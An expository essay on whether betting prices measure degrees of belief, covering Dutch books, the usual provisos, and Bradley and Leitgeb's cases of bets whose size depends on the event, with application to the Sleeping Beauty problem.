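# Do betting prices reveal what people believe? Bets whose size or value depends on the event

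## Why would anyone read a probability off a bet?

A person's credence in a proposition is the degree to which she believes it, written as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Philosophers also call it her subjective probability. Nobody can observe a credence directly, and few people could state their own to two decimal places, so anyone who wants to work with these numbers needs a way to measure them. Since the 1920s the classic way has been to look at bets. If someone will pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow, her credence in rain is taken to be 0.3. People reason the same way when they quote a prediction market's price as the chance of an event. The inference from price to belief is sound only under certain conditions, and philosophers still disagree about the full list.

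In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz compares the method to weighing. Heavier things push down their side of a balance, so we can assign a number to a lump of iron by choosing another lump as the standard kilogram and counting how many copies of it balance the iron. With belief, the dollar prize serves as the standard kilogram, and the measurement is the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket.

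### The arithmetic of a fair bet

A bet on a proposition A has a stake S and a price q, where q is a share of the stake. The buyer pays qS for a ticket. If A turns out true, the seller hands her S, and if not, she gets nothing. Net of the price, the two parties stand like this:

| | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| A is true | gains (1−q)S | loses (1−q)S |
| A is false | loses qS | gains qS |

"Stake" here means the buyer's and seller's money combined, although in everyday use it often means only what the bettor puts down. At a price of q, the betting odds are q to 1−q. A price of 0.3 gives odds of 3 to 7, so the buyer risks three dollars to win seven.

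Now take a person whose credence in A is 0.3 and who values every dollar the same. She is looking at a one-dollar ticket priced at 30 cents. She gives a 0.3 chance to gaining 70 cents and a 0.7 chance to losing 30 cents, so her expected gain is 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 30 = 21 − 21 = 0 cents. At 25 cents the same sum comes to plus 5 cents, and she should buy. At 35 cents it comes to minus 5, and she should leave the ticket alone or, better, sell one. For any credence c the expected gain from buying is

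c(1−q)S − (1−c)qS = (c−q)S,

which is zero exactly when q equals c, whatever the size of S. That price is her fair price, the one at which she is equally willing to take either side.

The bettor's willingness to take either side matters because buying a ticket at 20 cents shows only that her credence is at least 0.2. If she would buy at any price under 30 cents and sell at any price over it, she has shown that her credence is 0.3. Selling a ticket on A for q has the same result as buying a ticket on not-A for 1−q, as one can check from the table, so a fair price of 0.3 for rain implies a fair price of 0.7 for no rain.

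### What Ramsey and de Finetti wanted from bets

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey put this idea at the centre of probability theory in his essay *Truth and Probability* (1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti did the same from around 1930. Ramsey wanted a logic for partial belief. In ordinary logic, it is inconsistent to believe P while disbelieving "P or Q", and he thought that degrees of belief that break the laws of probability are inconsistent in the same way. To argue for this, he needed degrees of belief to be definite quantities, so he defined them by a person's willingness to bet. He measured the stakes in what he called ultimate values, because money only roughly reflects what people care about.

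De Finetti admired how Einstein and Mach had tied concepts in physics to procedures of measurement, and he wanted to do the same for probability. We can observe a person's decisions but not her opinions, so her decisions should be the evidence for her opinions. He wrote that talk of probability stayed at the level of "verbal diarrhoea" without some such link.

Their successors have run together three claims about how bets and beliefs connect, and it pays to keep them apart.

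The boldest claim is that to have a credence of 0.3 in rain is, by definition, to be someone who would buy a ticket worth $1 if it rains at any price below 30 cents and sell it at any price above. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, say that identifying belief with betting rates has long been common, and philosophers usually attribute the idea to de Finetti. A more modest claim is that the belief exists before the bet and the price, in good conditions, measures it. The weakest claim is that a person with credence 0.3 ought, other things being equal, to regard 30 cents as a fair price, whether or not she would ever place the bet.

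Few people still defend the definition. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, gives a reason to reject it. Anyone who says that people *ought* to obey the laws of probability must allow that they sometimes don't, so that a person can be confident of P and yet less confident of "P or Q". If a belief can fail to produce another belief that it should produce, it is hard to see why it could never fail to produce a preference about tickets. Christensen also imagines beings that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them thought P likelier than "P or Q", something would be wrong with its beliefs, even though it would have no betting preferences that could be at fault.

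Even de Finetti probably did not think that bets define probability. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, points out that he worried about bets giving the wrong answer, because people do not value money evenly or because a bookmaker gives them reasons to misstate their opinions. Those worries make sense only if a bet can be wrong about a person's probability, which it could not be if it defined that probability. In 1937 de Finetti had called it "trivial and obvious" that betting reveals probability. He later became less sure and moved to a method without a bookmaker, which penalises a forecaster according to how far her stated number is from the truth. Ramsey also changed his view. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* dropped the psychological reading of his earlier essay and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory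 that people act to maximise expected utility.

That leaves measurement and reasonableness. Christensen accepts both, with the caution that neither is a matter of what a belief consists in. On his account a credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at 2 to 1, other things being equal. One critic, Susan Vineberg, has complained that "sanctions" is vague and that any attempt to sharpen it smuggles preferences back in. The complaint has some force against Christensen's larger project, which is to derive the laws of probability without leaning on preferences. It does much less damage to the everyday thought that someone who is 30 percent sure of rain has a reason to think 30 cents about right, and the everyday thought is enough to raise the question of when price and belief come apart. (On the definition they never could, since whatever price a person settled on would be her credence.)

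### A Dutch book

The best-known use of betting prices is an argument that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone's fair price is 60 cents for a dollar ticket on A and also 60 cents for a dollar ticket on not-A. A bookmaker sells her both.

| | Ticket on A | Ticket on not-A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +40 cents | −60 cents | −20 cents |
| A is false | −60 cents | +40 cents | −20 cents |

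She has paid $1.20 for two tickets, and exactly one of them will pay a dollar. If she had priced them at 40 cents each, the bookmaker would have bought both from her for 80 cents and collected the dollar. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The bookmaker can make one without inside knowledge of A.

As in the example, any set of prices that breaks the laws of probability allows a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, that prices that obey the laws allow no Dutch book, at least with a finite number of bets. Philosophers call prices that allow no Dutch book coherent.

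Both theorems are about prices, and on their own they have nothing to do with belief. Hájek shows this in *Dutch Book Arguments* by numbering the argument's premises. The first premise is that your credences match your betting prices. The second is the theorem, which does nothing to support the first. Most of the problems discussed here concern the first premise.

Coherent betting prices need not match a person's beliefs. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.5 in A, but prices a ticket that pays $1 if A is true at 30 cents and one that pays $1 if A is false at 70 cents. Her prices add up to $1, so no bookmaker can be sure of taking money from her. Yet she expects to lose an average of 20 cents on every A ticket she sells. The Dutch book test rules out only sure losses, so her prices pass it, as would prices of 90 and 10 cents.

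The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who must post a price on a statement she knows to be either a truth of logic or a contradiction, though she cannot tell which. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, so she may do better to gamble on 0 or 1. But her evidence supports being about half confident, so a price chosen to avoid the sure loss will almost certainly differ from her actual confidence.

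### The usual provisos

Everyone who infers credences from betting prices adds the condition "other things being equal", and over the decades philosophers have specified much of what must be equal.

Reading a probability off a bet requires that each extra pound matter equally to the bettor. Daniel Bernoulli noticed in the eighteenth century that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man, and proposed that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm. Schwarz sets an exercise about someone who fits Bernoulli's formula, owns only £1, and has a credence of 1/2 in rain. She should not pay 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, because ending up with 60p would hurt her slightly more than ending up with £1.60 would please her. The most she should pay is about 38p, and the least she should accept for selling such a ticket is about 62p. So she has no single fair price, only a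 range of prices that contains her credence. If she had £1,000, the range would shrink to a small fraction of a penny, which is why people who elicit beliefs this way like small stakes.

Small stakes don't always solve the problem, though. Another of Schwarz's characters has £1.50, needs £1.70 for the bus, and faces a fifty-minute walk in the rain. A stranger offers to take his £1.50, toss a coin, and give him £1.70 if it lands heads. He is right to accept, but he pays 88 percent of the £1.70 prize for a bet on an event that he believes to degree 0.5.

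For the price to reveal belief, the bettor must also neither like nor dislike gambling itself. Someone who thinks betting is wrong will pay nothing for a ticket on a near-certainty, and someone who enjoys betting will overpay. Other people's feelings can affect the price too. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election while married to someone who hates his betting on politics. These problems concern the act of betting, whereas Bernoulli's concerned the value of the winnings.

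The other party should know no more about A than she does. If a stranger who may have seen how a coin landed is keen to sell you a ticket on heads, that is a reason to think it landed tails. Ramsey remarked that proposing a bet can change the opinion it was supposed to test.

Both sides of the bet also have to be open, and the bettor must be unable to foresee which one she will get. If she knows that she will be the buyer, she has a reason to name a low price. The traditional remedy is to let her name the price and let somebody else pick the side, much as one child cuts the cake and the other chooses. This works less well when she can guess the choice. Suppose that her credence is 0.3 and that she knows her opponent will buy at anything up to 80 cents. She should name 79, sell him the ticket, and expect a profit of 49 cents. De Finetti came to worry about this sort of game. He also restricted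 probabilities to events that somebody could in principle verify, since nobody loses money on a bet that never comes due.

A person who meets the first of these provisos is often called "risk-neutral", meaning that each extra dollar is worth the same to her however many she has. Finance also uses the word in a different sense. A risk-neutral *probability* is a number worked out from an asset's price by pretending that a risk-neutral person set it, even though the real traders may not be risk-neutral. Nau and McCardle (1991) describe such numbers as products of probabilities and marginal utilities, where a marginal utility is the value of one more dollar in the outcome concerned. Anyone who mistook the man at the bus stop for a risk-neutral bettor would conclude that he was at least 88 percent sure of heads.

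Nau and McCardle go further and hold that a person's probabilities and utilities are inseparable and to some extent indeterminate. If so, there may be no separate probability behind the price for a better method to find. The man at the bus stop seems hard to reconcile with that view, since we can easily explain his behaviour by assuming that he thinks heads and tails are equally likely and dislikes walking in the rain. Separating probabilities from utilities is much harder for events whose probabilities are less obvious than a coin toss's.

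In *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), Bradley and Leitgeb state the link between belief and bet with a bracketed list of provisos, which mentions risk-neutrality and utility linear in money and ends in an ellipsis. Their paper is about what else belongs on that list, and in particular about bets whose size depends on the event being bet on. Suppose a bettor values every dollar alike, has no feelings about gambling, knows as much as the other party and will take either side. Her expected gain was (c−q)S because S was the same in both rows of the table. If S depends on the event, can her fair price differ from her credence?

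## What happens when the size of a bet depends on the event it is about?

When the size of a bet depends on the event it is about, the price a person should pay can be very different from their credence, or degree of belief. A bettor who is exactly half sure that a coin fell Heads may be right to refuse to pay a penny for a ticket on Heads. Bradley and Leitgeb reached this result while arguing about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a woman wakes once or twice during an experiment and cannot tell whether she is waking for the first or second time. Philosophers disagree about what Beauty should believe, so Bradley and Leitgeb built two simpler cases in which the credence seems beyond dispute and only the price is odd.

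### Forged notes and imaginary bets

Suppose a bookmaker tosses a fair coin and offers a bet on Heads only if the coin has fallen Tails. Anyone who knows this should turn the bet down at any odds. Once she gets the offer, she can infer that the coin fell Tails, so her credence in Heads drops to about zero, and so does her price. This isn't yet a counterexample, because her price still matches her credence.

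To show that betting prices can differ from beliefs, Bradley and Leitgeb needed a case in which the bettor is offered a bet on Heads however the coin lands. They call their case Forgery. If the coin landed Tails, the money is real, but if it landed Heads, someone has swapped both her banknotes and the bookmaker's for worthless forgeries that neither of them can detect. The bettor knows about this arrangement.

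She should not bet £10 on Heads at even odds, because she would lose ten real pounds if the coin fell Tails and win ten forged ones if it fell Heads. Longer odds would not help, because forged pounds are worthless in any quantity. But she should be willing to sell tickets on Heads at any price above zero, since she would keep the buyer's real money after Tails and pay out only forged money after Heads. Her fair price for Heads is therefore zero. Yet her credence in Heads should still be 1/2, because the offer would have come and looked the same whichever way the coin fell, so it is no evidence about the coin.

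In the other case, Hallucination, the bettor receives two real offers of a bet on Heads, one after the other, if the coin falls Tails. If it falls Heads, she also seems to receive two offers, but she is hallucinating one of them and doesn't know which. If she accepts the imaginary one, she neither wins nor loses money on it. As before, she knows the set-up and her experiences are the same whichever way the coin fell, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2.

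Take an even-odds bet in which each side puts up a sum s (so that the total stake is 2s). For any offer she seems to be getting, there are four possibilities:

| Situation | Probability | Result of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Tails, the earlier real bet | 1/4 | −s |
| Tails, the later real bet | 1/4 | −s |
| Heads, the real bet | 1/4 | +s |
| Heads, the imaginary bet | 1/4 | 0 |

She loses an average of s/4 per offer, or s/2 over both offers, because she loses s twice after Tails and wins s once after Heads. The extra bet happens only after Tails, when she is certain to lose it. Without it, the game would be fair.

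Bradley and Leitgeb derive the four probabilities of 1/4 from Adam Elga's principle that a person should divide her credence equally among the positions she might occupy in a given world if they look alike from the inside. The result hardly depends on this principle. Suppose the bettor knows that this is the first offer. If the hallucination is equally likely to come at either stage, there is a 1/2 chance that the coin fell Tails and the bet is real, a 1/4 chance of Heads and a real bet, and a 1/4 chance of Heads and a hallucination. The average is still −s/4, so she should refuse the bet even when she knows what time it is.

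### A formula for the gap

Both cases come out of one piece of algebra. Let P be the bettor's credence in A, and let q be the quoted price of a ticket on A. Give each outcome a payoff weight, which is how much one nominal unit of the bet really counts there. Write w_A for the weight if A is true and w_N for the weight if it is not. A bet that turns out to be imaginary has a weight of 0, and one that she unknowingly makes twice has a weight of 2. For each nominal dollar of stake, the buyer really gains w_A(1−q) if A is true and really loses w_N·q if it is false. She breaks even when

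P·w_A·(1−q) = (1−P)·w_N·q.

Dividing both sides by (1−P)·w_N·(1−q) gives

q/(1−q) = [P/(1−P)] × [w_A/w_N].

The left side is the betting odds, and the right side is the odds that match her credence, multiplied by the ratio of the payoff weights. If the weights are equal, the ratio is 1 and the price equals her credence, as in the ordinary case. Only the ratio affects the price, so making the bet ten times larger in both outcomes doesn't change its fair price.

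The formula can also be tried on a case older than Forgery and Hallucination. In *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (2002), Frank Arntzenius described a coin-toss bet whose stakes double if the coin lands Tails.

| Bet | Credence | w_A | w_N | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery, on Heads | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hallucination, on Heads | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Arntzenius's bet, on Tails | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |

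In Arntzenius's bet, a ticket bought at 2/3 loses 67 cents on the dollar if the coin lands Heads. If it lands Tails, the ticket gains 33 cents twice, for a total of about 67 cents. In Hallucination, a ticket bought at 1/3 gains 67 cents once if the coin lands Heads and loses 33 cents twice if it lands Tails.

The distortion is not the same size everywhere. Here are the prices for a bet that counts double in one of the outcomes:

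| Credence in A | Price if the bet doubles when A is true | Price if it doubles when A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

The error in cents is largest for events of moderate probability. The proportional error is largest for unlikely events, where the price is roughly the credence times the ratio of the weights. Someone who reads a 2-cent price as a 2 percent chance may be wrong by a factor of two without noticing.

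A Dutch book would not expose the error either. Multiplying the odds on A by some ratio divides the odds on not-A by the same ratio, so the two prices still add up to one. They are 1/3 and 2/3 in Hallucination, and 0 and 1 in Forgery.

It is tempting to reply that nothing has really come apart. At a price of 2/3 in Arntzenius's bet, the buyer risks 67 cents to win 67 cents. That is an even-money bet, and she is 50 percent sure of winning it, so her price in real money matches her belief exactly. This seems right, and it limits what the examples can prove. They are no threat to the idea that credences should guide choices, since the whole calculation consists of multiplying credences by payoffs. They are a threat to anyone who sees only the price quoted on the ticket. An observer who also knows the weights can undo the damage by turning the formula round:

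P/(1−P) = [q/(1−q)] × [w_N/w_A].

In Hallucination, he can work back from a price of 1/3 to a credence of 1/2, but in Forgery no correction can recover the credence from the price. The fair price of Heads in Forgery is zero whether the bettor's credence is 1/2, 1/10 or 9/10, because the credence is multiplied by a weight of zero.

### Was the result new?

Bradley and Leitgeb say that earlier writers overlooked their condition. They distinguish it from the known reasons why a person's bets may not match her beliefs: the bookmaker knows more than she does, money is not always worth the same to her, or she expects to become irrational. The oversight does not surprise them, because the bettor must be in "a very peculiar epistemic state" in which she gets the bet only if a certain claim is true, yet cannot tell from getting the bet that the claim is true.

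Arntzenius's bet is a problem for this claim. Its size depends on the outcome and its fair price differs from the bettor's credence, so the mechanism had already been in print for four years by 2006. Bradley and Leitgeb do not cite it. They can still claim to have usefully extended the point from the size of a bet to its existence, and to have proposed adding the condition to the list of provisos for reading beliefs off bets in general.

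The gap doesn't require a peculiar state of mind either. In *Laying Sleeping Beauty to Rest*, Yamada produces it with dice, without tricks or drugs. You bet on an even number, and if you win, you may double your stake after the event. Since you lose a single stake or win on a double one, the fair profit is 50 cents for each dollar risked. That is a price of 2/3, though your credence in an even number is 1/2 throughout. In a weaker variant, you may double your stake only if a device gives a signal, which it does with probability c. Then w_A is 1 + c, and the fair price is (1+c)/(2+c). If the device signals when a second die shows a six, the price is 7/13, or about 54 cents.

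The bettor knows all the terms and is ignorant only of how the die will land, so nobody is deceiving her. Yamada compares the doubling to an option in finance, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to enlarge a position later. Such an option is worth paying for, and if the seller charges for it by raising the price of the bet, the price will no longer be a probability.

Yamada's dice also count against a rival explanation of the gap. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, attributes it to the bettor's uncertainty about where or when she is, when she may occupy more than one of the possible positions in turn. One of Rees's examples is the Puzzle of the Hats, which Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised. Three people sit in the dark, each wearing a hat that is black or white with equal probability. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so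 the group pays a bookmaker £3 for a ticket that returns £4 if the colours are mixed. When the lights go on, anyone who sees two matching hats gives mixed colours a probability of 1/2, because her own hat is equally likely to match them or differ. At that credence, she should be willing to sell the ticket back for £2. There is always at least one such person, so the bookmaker always makes £1.

The price of £2 is wrong. If the colours are mixed, exactly one person sees a matching pair, so hers is the only offer and she sells a ticket worth £4 for £2. If the colours are all the same, all three people see a matching pair and offer to sell, but the bookmaker buys only one ticket. Her offer, which would have made her £2, is therefore accepted one time in three. The weights for a ticket on mixed colours are 1 and 1/3, so the odds are (1/1) × 3, or 3 to 1. She should ask for £3, which eliminates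 the bookmaker's profit.

In all these cases, price and credence differ because the bet counts for more in one outcome than in the other. This can happen when bettors don't know where or when they are. Rees reaches the same 3 to 1 for the hats by treating the three players as a single decision-maker who is in several places. That explanation is too narrow to cover every case, because the person betting on Yamada's dice knows where and when she is.

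### What the bettor knows

When the size of a bet depends on the event, whether the price is distorted depends on what the bettor knows when she names that price. For example, a ticket on Heads might have a stake of $1 if the coin fell Heads and $2 if it fell Tails.

If she can read the stake on the ticket, she knows how the coin fell. A two-dollar ticket means it landed Tails, so she will pay nothing for it, while a one-dollar ticket means it landed Heads, so she will pay the full dollar. Her credence in Heads moves to 0 or 1 and her price moves with it, as in the version of Forgery where the bookmaker makes an offer only after Tails.

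Rabinowicz and Eriksson worry more than Bradley and Leitgeb about cases in which the offer of a bet changes the bettor's credence. The price matches her credence after she sees the offer, but an experimenter who uses bets to find out what people think usually wants the credence they had before. This is a fair objection to measuring belief by betting, but it doesn't apply to the norm that Bradley and Leitgeb were discussing, which concerns what a person with a given credence may accept at the time.

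If the stake is hidden but she knows the rule, she can no longer infer anything about the coin, so her credence stays at 1/2. But she knows the stake is twice as large when she loses as when she wins, so she will pay at most a third of it.

Finally, suppose that she doesn't know the stake varies. She thinks it is a dollar either way, and her fair price is 50 cents. An observer who takes this as her credence will be right. But if she buys the ticket at that price, she gains 50 cents after Heads and loses a dollar after Tails, an average loss of 25 cents. If she had sold the ticket instead, she would have gained 25 cents on average. A buyer who pays her credence c for a dollar ticket of this kind gains c(1−c)(w_A − w_N) dollars on average, which is negative whenever the bet is bigger in the outcome where she loses.

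Suspicion can also come in degrees. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that someone is forging the notes after Heads, then a pound won on Heads is worth 90 pence to her on average, while a pound lost on Tails is worth a pound. The odds are 0.9 and the price is about 47 pence. So the weights in the formula are her estimates of how much the bet will count in each outcome, and both are 1 when she suspects nothing.

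In one of Yamada's cases, the offer of a bet gives the bettor some evidence about the event. A device runs once if a die lands on an odd number and twice if it lands on an even number. Each run produces a signal with probability c. With each signal, the bettor gets an offer to bet on "even", and she forgets each bet as soon as she has made it. An offer is evidence for an even number because two runs are more likely than one to produce at least one signal. Yamada calculates that the bettor's credence in "even" should be (2−c)/(3−c), while the fair price is 2/3 for every c.

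| Chance of a signal (c) | Credence in "even" on getting an offer | Average number of bets if "even" | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0.67 |

The third column gives the average number of bets she makes after an even number, given that she makes at least one. After an odd number she can make only one. Her credence odds are (2−c) to 1 and the ratio of the weights is 2/(2−c), so their product is always 2. When signals are certain, an offer is no evidence at all and the gap is at its widest. When they are rare, an offer is good evidence, a second one is unlikely, and price and credence almost meet. (With c = 1 the set-up has the shape of the Sleeping Beauty problem, and many philosophers would reject Yamada's credence of 1/2 there.)

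This is a problem for the proviso at the end of Bradley and Leitgeb's paper. They propose adding to the usual list of conditions that the agent must not be "unaware of the fact" that the bet's size or existence is correlated with the outcome. But the bettor in Hallucination is aware of this, since they say she knows that one of the two bets after Heads will be imaginary. She meets their condition, so their norm permits her to bet at even odds, which they have just shown she should not do. The condition also excludes the woman who suspects nothing, although she can reasonably bet her credence, given what she knows.

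As worded, then, the proviso is backwards. A much better sentence shortly before it describes a correlation combined with an agent who is unaware of the size or existence of *the bet*. She must be unable to tell which bet she is facing. Rabinowicz and Eriksson retell Forgery this way, with a bettor who knows about the fake money, and Hájek's exceptions to the betting interpretation include the case in which the agent "sees a correlation" between the proposition and the bet's price, stake or placement. The proviso could be repaired by requiring that the bettor, after taking account of everything she can learn from the offer, does not suspect that the bet counts for more in one outcome than in the other.

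Rabinowicz and Eriksson also suggest a more realistic case, which they think makes the same point as Forgery. A bookmaker offers you a bet but will tell you which side is yours only after you accept. The offer does not change your probability for the proposition, but you suspect that he knows something, so you refuse even at odds that match your credence. This case works a little differently from Forgery. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that he knows the answer and will give you the losing side, and that otherwise he tosses a coin to choose your side. If you are 50 percent sure of the proposition, you lose a tenth of the stake on average at *every* price. The bet therefore has no fair price, whereas the bet in Forgery has one that is misleading. The old requirement that neither side should know more than the other already covers the bookmaker's bet.

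### Bets that may be called off

Philosophers have long known one kind of bet that applies only in some outcomes, and they find nothing paradoxical in it. De Finetti used such bets to define conditional probability, the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. In Hájek's description, the ticket pays a dollar if A and B are both true and nothing if B is true and A is false. If B is false, the seller calls off the bet and refunds the price.

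Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the home side wins tomorrow's match and is refunded if rain prevents play. The home side has a 48 percent chance of winning and a 32 percent chance of playing without winning, so there is an 80 percent chance of play. At a price of q dollars, the buyer breaks even on average when 0.48(1−q) = 0.32q, which gives q = 0.48/0.80 = 0.6. The fair price is therefore 60 cents, although the probability that the home side wins tomorrow is only 48 percent. The formula gives the same answer. If the home side wins, there must have been play, so w_A is 1. If it does not win, the bet stands in only 32 cases out of 52, so w_N is 32/52. The refund clause is printed on the ticket, so everyone reads the 60 cents as a probability *given that there is play* and sees no conflict with the buyer's beliefs.

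The bet in Forgery is also a conditional bet, although its terms don't say so. When forged notes change hands, nobody gains or loses anything, so the effect is the same as a refund. The bet is therefore a bet on Heads that is called off unless the coin fell Tails, and its price should be the probability of Heads given Tails, which is zero. The bettor in Hallucination who finds her wallet untouched has, in effect, also been refunded. The probability that her offer is real is 3/4, and the probability that it is real and the coin fell Heads is 1/4, so the fair price is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. In both cases the price accurately measures a conditional credence and should not be mistaken for an unconditional one.

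A bet that changes size can be analyzed the same way by splitting it into two tickets. Arntzenius's bet is equivalent to an ordinary ticket on Tails plus a second ticket on Tails that is called off unless the coin lands Tails. At a price of 2/3, the ordinary ticket is overpriced by a sixth of a dollar. The second ticket cannot lose, and it gains a third of a dollar half the time, so its average gain of a sixth of a dollar offsets the overpricing.

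The formula has the same form as Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence. Bayes's theorem multiplies the old odds on A by the ratio of how likely the evidence is if A is true to how likely it is if A is false. In the betting formula, the ratio of payoff weights replaces that ratio. A bettor with no evidence, whose bet is twice as large after Tails as after Heads, sets the price she would set on a fixed-size bet if she had evidence twice as likely after Tails as after Heads. An outsider who sees only the price cannot tell which situation she is in.

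Even with an open refund clause, the price you should pay for a bet can differ from your credence. Hájek gives an example adapted from Colin Howson. If the CIA is spying on you, you probably don't know it, because they are good at hiding. Your credence that you know, given that they are spying, should therefore be low. Yet you should pay a high price for a bet that you know the CIA is spying on you, if the bet is called off unless they are. The bet stands only if they are spying, so when you find out that it stands, you also learn that they are spying on you.

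## Does the Sleeping Beauty problem show a gap between price and belief?

Bradley and Leitgeb invented Forgery and Hallucination to answer an argument about Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands Tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this beforehand, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed Heads.

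One answer is 1/2. The coin is fair, and Beauty was already certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so waking seems to give her no evidence about the coin. Most philosophers who have published on the problem prefer the other answer, 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a hundred times, there would be about 50 wakings after Heads and 100 after Tails, so a third of all wakings would follow Heads. Bradley and Leitgeb call this "not a very good argument", and it does assume that wakings are the right thing to count.

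Adam Elga gave a better argument for 1/3 in 2000. The researchers will wake Beauty on Monday whatever happens, so they could put off the toss until Monday night. If they told her that it was Monday, she should then give Heads a probability of 1/2, so "Monday and Heads" is as likely as "Monday and Tails". If they told her that the coin had landed Tails, she would have no reason to favour either day, so "Monday and Tails" is as likely as "Tuesday and Tails". The three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands Heads in only one of them.

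Anyone who answers 1/2 (a "halfer", as opposed to a "thirder") has to reject part of this. David Lewis gave "Monday and Heads" a probability of 1/2 and each of the Tails possibilities 1/4. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday, and her credence that the fair coin lands Heads rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, even if nobody has tossed it yet. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, find this "rather difficult to swallow". Double halfers keep her credence at 1/2 after she learns the day, but they have to give up the usual rule for updating on evidence.

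| Position | Credence in Heads on waking | Credence in Heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis's halfer | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### Hitchcock's Dutch book

Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the matter with bets in his paper *Beauty and the Bets* (2004). Suppose Beauty's credence in Heads is always 1/2 and she bets in line with it. On Sunday, she accepts an even-odds bet of £15 on Tails, and at each waking she accepts one of £10 on Heads.

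| | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −£15 | +£10 | no bet | −£5 |
| Tails | +£15 | −£10 | −£10 | −£5 |

Beauty loses £5 whatever happens. Hitchcock's bookmaker sleeps when she does and takes the same drug, so he knows no more than she does and must offer the same bet each time they wake.

The rule about repeating the offer also protects thirders. Joseph Halpern proposed a Dutch book against them in which Beauty bets £15 on Heads on Sunday and then, on Monday, risks £20 on Tails to win £10. She loses £5 however the coin lands, but only if the bookmaker stays away on Tuesday. If she knows that he will stay away, she can infer from his arrival that it is Monday, and she should reject the second bet. If he repeats the offer on Tuesday, she wins £10 twice after Tails and ends up £5 ahead.

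To escape Hitchcock's book, Beauty must demand £20 in winnings for every £10 she risks on Heads. She then gains £5 after Heads and loses £5 after Tails. Yamada's *Beauty, Odds, and Credence* shows that any other odds expose her to a sure loss. Suppose she risks £1 on Heads at each waking to win £k, so that Tails costs her £2 in all. If k is less than 2, the bookmaker offers her an even-odds bet on Tails on Sunday, with a stake of £s between k and 2. She ends up with k − s pounds after Heads and s − 2 after Tails, both negative. If k is more than 2, he takes the opposite side of every bet and picks an s between 2 and k. If k is exactly 2, no such s exists, and he cannot guarantee her a loss.

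Odds of 2 to 1 against Heads equal a price of 1/3, and Hitchcock concluded that Beauty's credence in Heads must be 1/3. Bradley and Leitgeb agree with him about the price but deny that the credence follows. (Their text twice has "Tails" where the argument needs "Heads", so Hitchcock seems to recommend a credence of 1/3 in Tails.) They argue that Beauty should refuse the even-odds bets because the Tuesday bet is offered only if it will lose. The Monday bet is fair, but she can't tell it apart from the Tuesday one. On their view her credence can stay at 1/2 while her price is 1/3, as in Hallucination.

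### How much is Beauty like the hallucinating bettor?

Bradley and Leitgeb think it is "a small step" from Hallucination to Sleeping Beauty. They replace the imaginary offer with a day of sleep and add the drug so that Beauty cannot learn anything from a second offer. They challenge Hitchcock to name information that Beauty has and the hallucinating bettor lacks.

One possible difference is that Beauty can rule out a position that the hallucinating bettor can't. The hallucinating bettor might be in any of four equally likely positions, including one in which the coin fell Heads and the offer is imaginary. The corresponding position for Beauty is being asleep on Tuesday after Heads, which she can rule out because she is awake. If she started with four equal chances and removed that one, she would give Heads a probability of 1/3. The hallucinating bettor's price of 1/3 was her credence in Heads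 *given that the offer is real*, and Beauty already knows that hers is real. A halfer will reply that Beauty could never have found herself asleep and wondering about the coin, so there was no fourth possibility to remove.

Bovens and Rabinowicz state the difference more generally. They accept that price and credence differ in Forgery and Hallucination, but think Bradley and Leitgeb may have confused the chance that the bet now on offer is real with the number of real bets the bettor will get over the whole experiment. Either can depend on the coin.

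| | Chance that this offer is real, after Heads | After Tails | Expected number of real bets, after Heads | After Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hallucination | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sleeping Beauty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A bettor needs better odds if an offer is more likely to be real when the bet will lose. The same is true of the hats puzzle when all the players bet according to their credences, because a player's offer to sell is more likely to lead to a deal when the seller will lose. In Sleeping Beauty, every offer is real, and only the number of bets depends on the coin. It isn't obvious why Beauty, when deciding about one bet, should care how many others there are.

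### One bet under two theories of choice

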